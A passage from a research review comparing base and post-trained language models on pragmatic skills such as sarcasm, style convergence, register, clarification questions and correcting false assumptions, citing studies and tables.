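Large models have not always outperformed small trained classifiers. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that eleven large models given only prompts did worse than smaller models trained to detect sarcasm. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and the much smaller RoBERTa, both fine-tuned to detect humour, scored 0.85 and 0.86 on F1, which penalises both missed jokes and false alarms. However, detecting a joke is easier than explaining it, and a small model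 may only need to recognise the typical wording of jokes.

### Few comparisons of base and tuned models

Gole and Miranskyy also tested models without any training on sarcasm. The largest GPT-3 base model failed to answer "yes" or "no" for 95 per cent of the comments. When the researchers forced it to choose one, it was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Two versions of GPT-4, which had been through post-training, scored 70 and 72 per cent. But Llama 2's chat models did little better than chance, so general post-training was not enough. GPT-3 also saw no solved examples in this test, although such examples had raised its score considerably on the yes-or-no test.

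The sarcasm task in *PUB* allows a cleaner comparison, because Sravanthi and colleagues gave it to both base and chat versions of Llama 2. One speaker makes a remark and another says yes, then adds a figurative phrase that either supports the remark or mocks it. The model must decide whether the second speaker really agrees. Models with more than 13 billion parameters did about 13 points worse on this task than on a similar one without sarcasm, while people did equally well on both.

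Sravanthi and colleagues do not single out sarcasm when they compare the base and chat models, but they report that the largest base model's answers on the sarcasm task had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's answers. If "agrees" and "sarcastic" were equally common, the model and people would have given the same answer on about 67 per cent of items. People's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the official answers, or about 97 per cent agreement on the same assumption.

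Tsvilodub and colleagues, who found a small overlap between the components used for tracking beliefs and those used for pragmatics, included both this sarcasm task and the stories from Hu and colleagues. Their comparison of base and fine-tuned models combined these with other pragmatic tests, so it doesn't show whether understanding irony depends on fine-tuning either.

*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) offers weak evidence that instruction tuning matters for metaphor. It examined how seven instruction-tuned models represent metaphors internally. The researchers also tested versions without instruction tuning, but did not analyse them further because they recognised and interpreted metaphors too poorly. The tuned models may have learned to interpret metaphors in post-training, or only to follow the format of the test.

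*MetaphorStar* (2026) suggests that the benefits of size and training can depend on each other, at least for metaphors in images. It reports that before training on the task, a model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly lower on open-ended questions than one with 3 billion, at 2.34 against 2.44. After reinforcement learning on the task, models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 3.06, 3.22 and 3.94. Testing the models only before this training would have shown little benefit from size.

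Training on one subject can also help with another. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) describes a test in which models explain about 300 cartoon captions. Models whose reasoning training covered only science, technology and mathematics still did well, although giving models more time to reason had mixed results. The models with this narrow training probably learned about jokes in pretraining, and the reasoning training may have helped them connect the parts of a joke.

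It is still unclear whether scale or post-training does more to improve how models understand irony and sarcasm, because few researchers have published comparisons of matched base and tuned models. A useful comparison would also need to include sincere remarks. In an example from *PUB*, one speaker calls a book a quick, entertaining read, and another agrees that reading it is "a fun little jog". Llama 2's largest base model took this for sarcasm. A test with only ironic remarks would reward a bias towards sarcastic readings. Researchers could avoid this by pairing each ironic remark with the same words in a situation where they are sincere, then measuring how well each checkpoint tells the two apart.

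## Matching tone, style and register

Matching a tone is a speaker skill, unlike understanding irony, which is a listener skill, and it involves at least three abilities. Suppose a student types "gonna miss the deadline lol, can u write to my prof" to a chatbot. If the chatbot answers "sure, what's the excuse?", it has adapted to the student's style. It then has to write the email in a more formal register, because the reader is a professor. If the student then says "make it more apologetic", the chatbot has to adopt a tone on request.

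Matching tone, style and register takes several skills, and a model could be good at one and poor at another. Copying a student's writing style only requires continuing the pattern in the prompt. Writing an email from the student to a professor requires knowledge of how students usually address professors. Making that email apologetic also requires the model to change its usual tone on request.

### Converging on the other speaker

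People in conversation start to talk like each other, mostly without noticing. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do the same. They gave a model the first five turns of a dialogue between two people, then had it write the sixth turn and every second turn after that, in place of one speaker. The dialogues came from material for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. The sixteen models were the base and tuned versions of four sizes of Llama 3 and four of Gemma 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

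The researchers compared each reply with the turn just before it in four ways:

- Length: the score is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two turns. A reply of 8 words to a turn of 12 scores 0.8.
- Function words: the same formula, applied to nine classes of small words such as pronouns, articles and negations.
- Names: how far the proper nouns in the two turns overlap.
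- New words: the share of the reply's words that the previous turn did not contain. A low share means more convergence.

They then scored the human speaker's original reply and a random line from another conversation in the same way. Sixteen models and three collections of dialogue gave 48 comparisons for each measure. On every measure, models converged significantly more than the random line in at least 81 per cent of comparisons. They converged more than people did in 79 per cent of comparisons on new words, 62.5 per cent on length and only 35 per cent on names.

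Base models generally converged more than tuned ones. Names were the exception. Tuned models repeated them more often than people did, while base models were closer to the human rate. Larger models were slightly closer to people on three of the four measures, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Blevins and her co-authors suspect that convergence comes from pretraining. Most documents keep to one style, so a model that predicts the next word learns to continue in the style it has just seen. Post-training then encourages the model to add something new. If so, developers do not have to teach convergence, and post-training mostly reduces it.

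However, a high score does not always mean that a model has adapted to the other speaker. Only 27 per cent of the previous turns contained a quantifier such as "some", so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will usually match by accident. In one dialogue, a customer buying flowers says, "I will take ten." The human shop assistant offers to add "some baby's breath", while the largest base Llama model asks, "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply counts as the better match because, like the customer's turn, it has no quantifier. Tuned models have the opposite problem with conjunctions, which they use too often. When a shop assistant points out where the medicine is, the largest base Gemma model says, "Thank you." Its tuned version says, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?"

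### Why tuned models share more grammar but reuse less

The tuned model's longer reply also has more chances to share grammar with the previous turn. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, took the same models' replies to the learners' dialogues and used a parser to break each turn into grammatical rules, such as the rule that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. For each rule in a person's turn, Eberstadt recorded whether the reply used it too.

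In all eight pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version reused more of the person's rules. Across the pairs, tuning multiplied the odds of reuse by 1.56. But when Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, tuning multiplied the odds by 0.60, so tuned models were less likely than base models to reuse a rule.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a person's turn contains ten rules. The base model replies with four rules, two of them from the person's turn. The tuned model gives a longer reply with ten rules, three of them from the person's turn. The tuned model has reused more of the person's rules (30 per cent, against 20 per cent for the base model), but a smaller share of its own rules match the person's (30 per cent, against 50 per cent). At that rate, a tuned reply with only four rules would share about one with the person's turn.

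The last two columns below compare each model with the person it replaced, for replies with the same number of rules. A figure of 1 means the model was as likely as the person to reuse a rule.

| Model | Rules reused, base (%) | Rules reused, tuned (%) | Odds relative to people, base | Odds relative to people, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 16.3 | 25.7 | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3B | 15.8 | 22.4 | 2.02 | 1.22 |
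| Llama 8B | 16.3 | 21.7 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Llama 70B | 15.9 | 20.8 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| Gemma 1B | 16.7 | 18.9 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 4B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 2.45 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 12B | 15.5 | 20.7 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 27B | 14.4 | 22.6 | 1.98 | 0.92 |

When the amount of structure is the same, base models converge much more than people do and tuned models are closer to the human level, as in the earlier study. Size has no consistent effect. As tuned models get larger, reuse falls in the Llama family but rises in the Gemma family.

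Eberstadt also compared each reply with an unrelated turn from a different conversation. Tuned replies shared more grammar than base replies even with these turns, which the models had never seen. This is further evidence that much of the extra overlap comes from tuned models writing more. The adjustment for structure is statistical, though, so it cannot show how a tuned model would write if its replies were kept short. The experiment also limited models, but not people, to 40 tokens per reply, and two turns may share some grammar simply because they are on the same topic.

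### Convergence in real conversations

In these experiments, the models were completing someone else's conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) looks at real conversations with ChatGPT, taken from WildChat, in eight languages. It measures how much more often a reply has some feature when the previous message has it too than replies do overall. For example, if ChatGPT used a negation in 50 per cent of all its replies but in 71 per cent of its replies to messages with a negation, it would score 0.21.

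ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it. In English, the average scores for function words were 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for users. The gap was wider for common nouns, at 0.442 and 0.141. Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converged on each other in two collections of human dialogue. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Neither side's convergence grew consistently over the conversation.

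The noun score probably overstates how much ChatGPT copies style, because an assistant that answers a question about a contract has to use nouns like "contract". One of the human collections, a set of technical support chats, offers a partial check. In those chats, the person giving help converged on nouns no more than the person asking for it. But the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text, so ChatGPT had far more room to repeat its users' nouns.

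These conversations cannot show which stage of training is responsible, because they involved only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Blevins did not try to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. A tuned model may converge less than its base version but still more than a person.

### Writing in the right register

A model sometimes needs to write in a different register from its user's, such as when it drafts an email for a student. To test whether models can write in different registers, linguists count grammatical features that people use at different rates in different situations. Most of this work uses a list of more than 60 features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, including past-tense verbs, contractions and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development").

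In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and transcripts of speech. They asked the models for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

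The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose regardless of genre. GPT-4o used nominalisations at about twice the human rate and present participial clauses at 5.3 times. One of its sentences has two such clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23 per cent of its texts.

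The 70-billion-parameter models wrote in much the same style as the 8-billion-parameter ones. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to use the features to identify the source of a text, which could be a person or any of the six models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same kind of model.

Human-like averages do not guarantee good writing. The base models tended to repeat themselves, and one text by the smaller base model contained the name "Deborah" 308 times. The study also compares only the start and end of Llama 3's post-training, so it can't show whether SFT or preference optimisation changed the style.

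Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on a wider range of models. They combined Biber's features into his six dimensions of register. One runs from involved writing, such as a chatty letter, to informational writing, such as a report, and another from narrative to non-narrative. For each dimension, they calculated a model's average shift from what the human author wrote next. They divided this shift by a standard error estimated from the differences between the first and second parts of the human texts, because people also change style within a text. They then combined the six results into one overall distance.

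The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters matched human writing most closely. Overall, its writing differed from the human text about as much as two parts of the same human text differ from each other. Its tuned version failed completely on some texts. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on a dimension where most other models did badly. One memoirist reflects on how she used to say "hope so" as a kind of apology. The base Llama model continued in the same plain voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

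Pretraining teaches models to continue a text, so this kind of test favours base models. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text, and Milička and colleagues asked them for at least five thousand words, which may have affected how they wrote. Prompting had a large effect in another part of the study. Given the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in a style closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt.

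The amount of pretraining text in a language also seems to matter. Models were much worse at imitating Czech texts than English ones, and davinci-002 and both versions of Llama could not produce usable Czech. However, the English and Czech scores are not strictly comparable, because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows and the two sets of texts may differ in size.

### Less variety after tuning

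Averages can also hide a loss of variety. If a model made half its texts too formal and the other half too casual, its average shift could be zero. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by comparing whole collections of texts. Their measure depends on how similar texts are to one another on Biber's features:

distance = similarity among human texts + similarity among model texts − 2 × similarity between human and model texts

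Each term is an average similarity over pairs of texts. Suppose the averages are 0.60 among human texts, 0.64 among model texts and 0.60 between the two groups. The distance is then 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.04. Human and model texts are as similar to each other as human texts are among themselves, so the whole distance comes from the model's texts being more alike than human texts are. For comparison, two random samples of 600 human texts were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart.

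Nieth and colleagues tested seven tuned models on five registers: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, stories and news. The prompts described a situation, such as the people in a conversation and their topic, rather than giving a text to continue, so the models had to work out the register themselves. No model came within the human range on any register, even with up to three human examples in the prompt.

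The examples usually helped only a little, though they greatly improved the stories and news that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. Size did not decide the ranking, as Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, ahead of models with 70 billion. The models' texts also varied less than human texts in every register except conversation, but in conversation every model sounded less involved than people do.

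The researchers did not test base models, which tend not to follow such instructions, so the loss of variety could in principle come from pretraining. The comparisons of base and tuned Llama models make post-training the more likely cause, at least for the shift in average style. It is less clear whether post-training removed the ability to write in other styles or only made models less likely to use it. Briefly training a tuned model on human texts from one register would help answer this, especially if its writing then improved in other registers too.

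The habits persist when people ask a model to preserve or imitate someone's style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that when six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models change more than they should even when asked only to correct grammar. They used essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that, since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. Edits by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all moved the essays in a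 similar direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

If many people use such tools, their writing may become more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts that found this effect, although the overall meaning of the texts did not change.

### Did scale give GPT-4.5 better social sense?

The best-known claim about how scale affects tone comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model yet and presented it as an example of what more pretraining can do. It said the model had greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence, and was better at picking up subtle cues and unstated expectations.

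In one example, OpenAI showed two replies to a user who was struggling after failing a test. GPT-4.5 sympathised briefly and asked whether the user wanted to talk about it or a distraction. The other reply listed six pieces of advice, from analysing what went wrong to making a study plan. In three sets of comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 per cent of queries.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also credited new post-training techniques, which use data from smaller models, with improving the model's grasp of nuance and its natural conversation. GPT-4.5 therefore differed from GPT-4o in both size and post-training, and OpenAI reported no comparison that separates their effects. The example about the failed test could reflect either scale or post-training. A model that replies with a list may understand that the user is upset but have learned in post-training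 that raters like thorough advice. Developers can also train a model to be warmer in general, which changes its disposition and has drawbacks.

### A persona in the Turing test

An experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen shows how much depends on the prompt. In their version of the Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a program at once and decides which is the person. If judges can't tell the two apart, they will choose the program about half the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two prompts. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

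These are the shares of five-minute conversations in which judges chose the program as the human:

| Program | Without persona (%) | With persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23 | not applicable |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The persona raised its score by 37 points without further training, so the model could already write in this style. In a later test with fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 with a persona 59 per cent of the time and Llama 56 per cent.

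The results give only limited support to OpenAI's claim. When neither model had a persona, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 15 points. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona widened the gap to 52 points. GPT-4.5 also did no better than Llama when neither had a persona. A model that is good at judging unstated expectations might have adopted a casual manner to pass as human without being told to. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks models are better at appearing human than at working out what that would take.

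The persona helped the models by telling them which kind of person to imitate, so the experiment tests whether they can adopt a tone on request, not whether they can choose one. It also doesn't show whether that ability came from scale or post-training, because Jones and Bergen did not compare base and tuned versions, and GPT-4.5 and Llama differ in far more than size.

Post-training may still explain why the models needed the prompt. Judges tended to trust partners who made small typing errors, didn't know things or answered informally, while developers usually train chat models to be correct, knowledgeable and polished. A persona prompt can suppress these traits well enough for a short chat. This doesn't show that the same prompt would make a model's essays or news reports match human writing, because judges in a five-minute conversation see only a few short messages and don't measure grammatical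 features such as the rate of nominalisations.

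## Asking for clarification and correcting false assumptions

A reply can have the right tone and still fail because the model guessed what the user wanted. The student who asked a chatbot to write to a professor did not say which assignment was late or why. A friend would probably have asked, but a chatbot can invent an illness and still produce a polite, well-organised email. Nothing in the email shows that the illness is a guess, so the student may not notice until after sending it.

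People in conversation rely on common ground, the facts and beliefs that both sides take for granted. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) explains that they maintain most of it implicitly, through small signals that they have understood. Each person's assumptions often become visible only when they misunderstand each other.

Some of this work is explicit, and linguists call the moves that do it grounding acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three of them:

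- Clarification: checking what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean the essay or the lab report?"
- Follow-up question: asking for more on the same topic, as in "How late is it?"
- Acknowledgement: a message that only signals understanding, such as "I see."

### Comparing models with people, turn by turn

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. Each conversation had an expert, such as the teacher. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and told it to write the next message as the expert. They could then compare the model's message with the expert's actual one. They used GPT-4 to label the grounding acts after checking its labels against their own.

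They measured how often each act occurred and used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure whether models used it in the same places as people. Suppose a counsellor and a model each ask follow-up questions in 30 of 100 messages. By chance, their choices would overlap in 9 messages, which gives a kappa of 0. If they overlap in 15, kappa is about 0.29.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, it never asked for clarification. In the English lessons, it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6 against 12.0 per cent of messages), but mostly at different points (kappa 0.17).

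Perfect agreement is unrealistic, because two good counsellors may also choose different moments for these acts. When pairs of counsellors continued the same 50 conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications.

### What SFT and DPO changed

To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages. They first ran SFT on synthetic conversations and saved ten checkpoints. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, starting from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with people, and saved ten more.

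The amount of SFT had no detectable effect on agreement. During DPO, agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. DPO started from the best SFT checkpoint, so some drop was likely by chance, but that would not explain a decline that continues across the DPO checkpoints. The ten DPO checkpoints all came from one training run, so they are not independent tests.

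The researchers also tested Llama 7B models that another team had trained on human preferences, some with DPO and some with PPO, a reinforcement learning method often used for RLHF. These are the results on emotional support, with kappa in brackets:

| Model | Follow-ups (%) | Acknowledgements (%) | Clarifications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0 (0.18) | 12.1 (0.27) | 0.5 (0.12) |
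| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0 (0.15) | 19.1 (0.19) | 0.9 (0.10) |
| Llama, base | 15.6 (0.18) | 15.3 (0.23) | 3.0 (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2 (0.19) | 16.7 (0.29) | 2.2 (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2 (0.12) | 16.1 (0.18) | 2.1 (0.05) |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1 (0.13) | 14.1 (0.20) | 2.6 (0.07) |

Shaikh and colleagues write that preference optimisation reduced grounding acts whatever the model or method, but in their table Mistral acknowledged and clarified more often after DPO, and only its follow-ups became rarer. The clarification figures are very uncertain, since they amount to about five clarifications before DPO and ten after. Agreement with people fell in every case.

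The base Llama model asked for clarification about as often as people did, but seldom in the same places. Pretraining apparently taught it to ask but not when to ask, so later training cannot simply restore a skill the base model never fully had.

### Why preference data may discourage questions

The preference data is the likely cause. In UltraFeedback, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs would therefore train a model to ask fewer questions. However, the count included every kind of question, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining a model on balanced pairs.

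The bias makes sense if raters see only one reply at a time. An email to the professor looks more helpful than the question "Which assignment is it?", because the question only helps a turn later, when the model writes an email the student can use.

A prompt fixed only part of the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy without overdoing it, follow-ups rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of its messages, far above the human rate. The researchers call the improvement in agreement minimal, although kappa for follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, higher than for any other model they tested. Kappa for clarifications stayed at about zero.

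### Misunderstandings in real chats

The models were role-playing in these conversations, and most chatbot users are not looking for a counsellor. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real use from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

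Users corrected a chatbot in 18 per cent of their turns, but a human assistant in only 3 per cent. Chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, and human assistants in 5 per cent. Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In WildChat, users signalled a problem in 12 per cent of their first turns after a reply, and when they did, they signalled one again in the next turn 30 per cent of the time. Some requests are harder than others, so the first failure may not have caused the second.

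The study's best-known figure, that models clarify a third as often as people, compares chatbots (2 per cent of turns) with their own users (6 per cent). The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. Their tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that good assistants ask for clarification only when they need it.

To test this selectivity, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some requests are clear, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", badly need a clarifying question. The seven chat models they tested averaged 23 per cent accuracy, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The models were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent when one was.

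A small model trained to predict trouble from the user's request alone then decided when to add an instruction to ask for clarification. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 per cent, so the chat model could ask but rarely did by default. The score may overstate the gain, because a similar predictor had chosen and labelled the test items. Such predictors were also only modestly better than chance at forecasting what users did next.

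### Missing information and reasoning training

Larger models do not seem to be much better at noticing that a request is incomplete. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that nobody could answer as asked. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. A model passed if it asked for clarification, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference.

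Post-training made more difference, but not always in the direction the Mistral experiment suggests. In the Tülu 3 models, which have a public checkpoint for each stage, SFT and DPO both tended to help on most kinds of question. But when the context lacked a needed detail, as with the dog's weight, performance dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such prompts. The benchmark also counts a simple caveat as a pass, so DPO can make a model more willing to withhold an answer while making its questions less like a person's.

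Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made models worse at saying when a question lacks the facts needed to answer it. Two models with extra training in reasoning did 24 per cent worse on average than the chat models they came from, even in mathematics, and often invented the missing facts. A reward for correct final answers gives a model no reason to say that a question can't be answered.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in mostly newer models. Across six pairs of chat and reasoning models, the chat models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning models did worse. The reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then kept reasoning. The researchers trained four small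 models with a penalty for reasoning past the point where the model had established whether anything was missing. These models did 14.7 per cent better on average at recognising unanswerable questions, still answered the others well and wrote 44 per cent less reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

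If judging single replies discourages questions, developers can judge what a reply leads to. *CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), does this with a second language model that plays the user and knows what the user really wants. For each possible reply, the software simulates three continuations of up to two more turns, and the reply's reward is the average over them of

*S* − min(λ*T*, 1) + *J*

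Here *S* is success at the task, *T* is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that another model gives for engagement. Asking a question does not immediately add to *S*, but it can lead to a higher reward than guessing if the simulated user's answer improves the result.

In one test conversation, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B model immediately wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model asked about such choices first and eventually produced working code. Its question scored lower than the original model's unrequested extras on immediate helpfulness, but higher when judged on the simulated continuations.

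The benefits carried over to real people in a study where 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant. Those using the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those using the original and took 10.4 per cent less time. A version that was prompted but not trained to ask questions irritated some users by repeating its questions.

Training on coding conversations also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3 per cent, but answered only 72.3 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4 per cent. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, the trained model does better overall only when more than about a third of all questions are ambiguous. Where a wrong guess could do serious harm, as with a drug dose,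 the training could be worthwhile even if far fewer questions are ambiguous.

Other methods try to make the questions more selective. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses ordinary preference training, but raters choose between replies after seeing the next exchange. This worked better than rating single replies. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes details from a complete request and rewards the model for asking about them, so a vague question like "Can you tell me more?" receives little reward.

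A model that knows when to ask for clarification can still fail to answer correctly. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), SFT quickly taught models when to ask, but when a Llama model correctly chose to ask, it gave the right final answer only 28 per cent of the time. One reason is that a model can recognise an ambiguous question and then ask about the wrong thing.

Post-training can therefore make models ask for clarification again, and some of the newest results suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for explaining what was missing from unanswerable questions. Its clarifications improved during training, and so did its accuracy on answerable questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a trained assistant asked people fewer yes-or-no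 questions and got better results with about half as many tokens (2,698 against 5,563). Neither result shows that models now ask at the same moments as people do, and this agreement is what declined under DPO.

### Correcting a false assumption

A question may rest on a false belief rather than lack information. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. To answer well, a model has to identify this assumption, detect that it is false and correct the user instead of answering the question as asked.

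*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims, phrased as requests with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. With reasoning switched on, models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 per cent when the user demanded an article.

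Reasoning helped more than size did. It raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent, slightly above the 66.3 per cent scored by the model four times larger. But the smaller model's accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent, so part of its gain came from disagreeing more often. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that caught more false assumptions usually also rejected more true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 per cent of the false assumptions but accepted only 33 per cent of the true ones.

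In a sample of 100 WildChat questions, only about 13 contained a false presupposition. At that rate, a model that accepted every assumption would be right 87 per cent of the time, while a model with Gemini's error rates would be right about 41 per cent of the time. These figures weight all errors equally, but a false belief about cancer treatment may do far more harm than an unnecessary correction. Still, training a model to contradict users more often will not help much unless it can also check the facts.

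### Recognising a correction and making one

A model that fails to correct a user may still be able to recognise a good correction. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested models as both speakers and listeners on the same items. As speakers, the models replied to requests containing false assumptions, which came from two German collections about politics. As listeners, they saw the request, the false assumption and a reply, and decided whether the reply accepted the assumption, rejected it or was unclear.

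| Model | Scenarios, speaker (%) | Scenarios, listener (%) | Claims, speaker (%) | Claims, listener (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33 | 10 | 38 |
| Llama 8B | 16 | 44 | 21 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 78 | 38 | 63 |

This was the clearest gap in the study, but it is weaker evidence of hidden understanding than it looks. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, so Mistral may have barely understood the task. The listener's task was also easier than the speaker's, because the prompt stated the false assumption that a speaker has to notice without help.

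Sieker and Zarrieß then asked whether judging an item correctly predicts replying to it correctly. Their measure is

Δ = *P*(speaker right | listener right) − *P*(speaker right | listener wrong)

On the second collection, GPT-4o replied correctly to 60.9 per cent of the items it had judged correctly and to 4.9 per cent of the others, a difference (Δ) of 56 points. For Llama 8B, Δ was −17 points, so it replied correctly less often to the items it had judged correctly than to the others.

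A bias in judging could produce either result. If a model judges its own replies, as the design suggests, and calls every one a rejection, it will be right as a listener exactly when it was right as a speaker. Δ would then be 100 points without any understanding. GPT-4o seems to have a milder form of this bias. Its scores imply that it correctly labelled about 95 per cent of its replies that rejected the assumption, but only about 41 per cent of the rest.

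Models can also do better as speakers than as judges. In another task, models had to choose between phrases such as "the sun" and "a sun", where the second wrongly suggests that there are several. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly as speakers but judged only 86 and 82 per cent of the sentences correctly, respectively, so how well a model judges other models' replies doesn't reliably predict how it will reply itself.

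All 14 models in the study had been through instruction tuning or similar training, and Sieker and Zarrieß make no claim about why the two skills differ. Preference training may have taught the models not to contradict users, or false assumptions may be harder for them to detect when nobody has pointed them out.

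## Saying how sure one is

A model that can't check a fact can still warn the user that it might be wrong. If the student asks how late the university accepts essays, for example, the chatbot can reply, "Probably up to a week, but check with your department." To hedge usefully, a model has to assign higher probabilities to answers that are more likely to be right, and it has to put the difference into words. If it does only the first, all its answers will sound equally sure.

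### Measuring calibration

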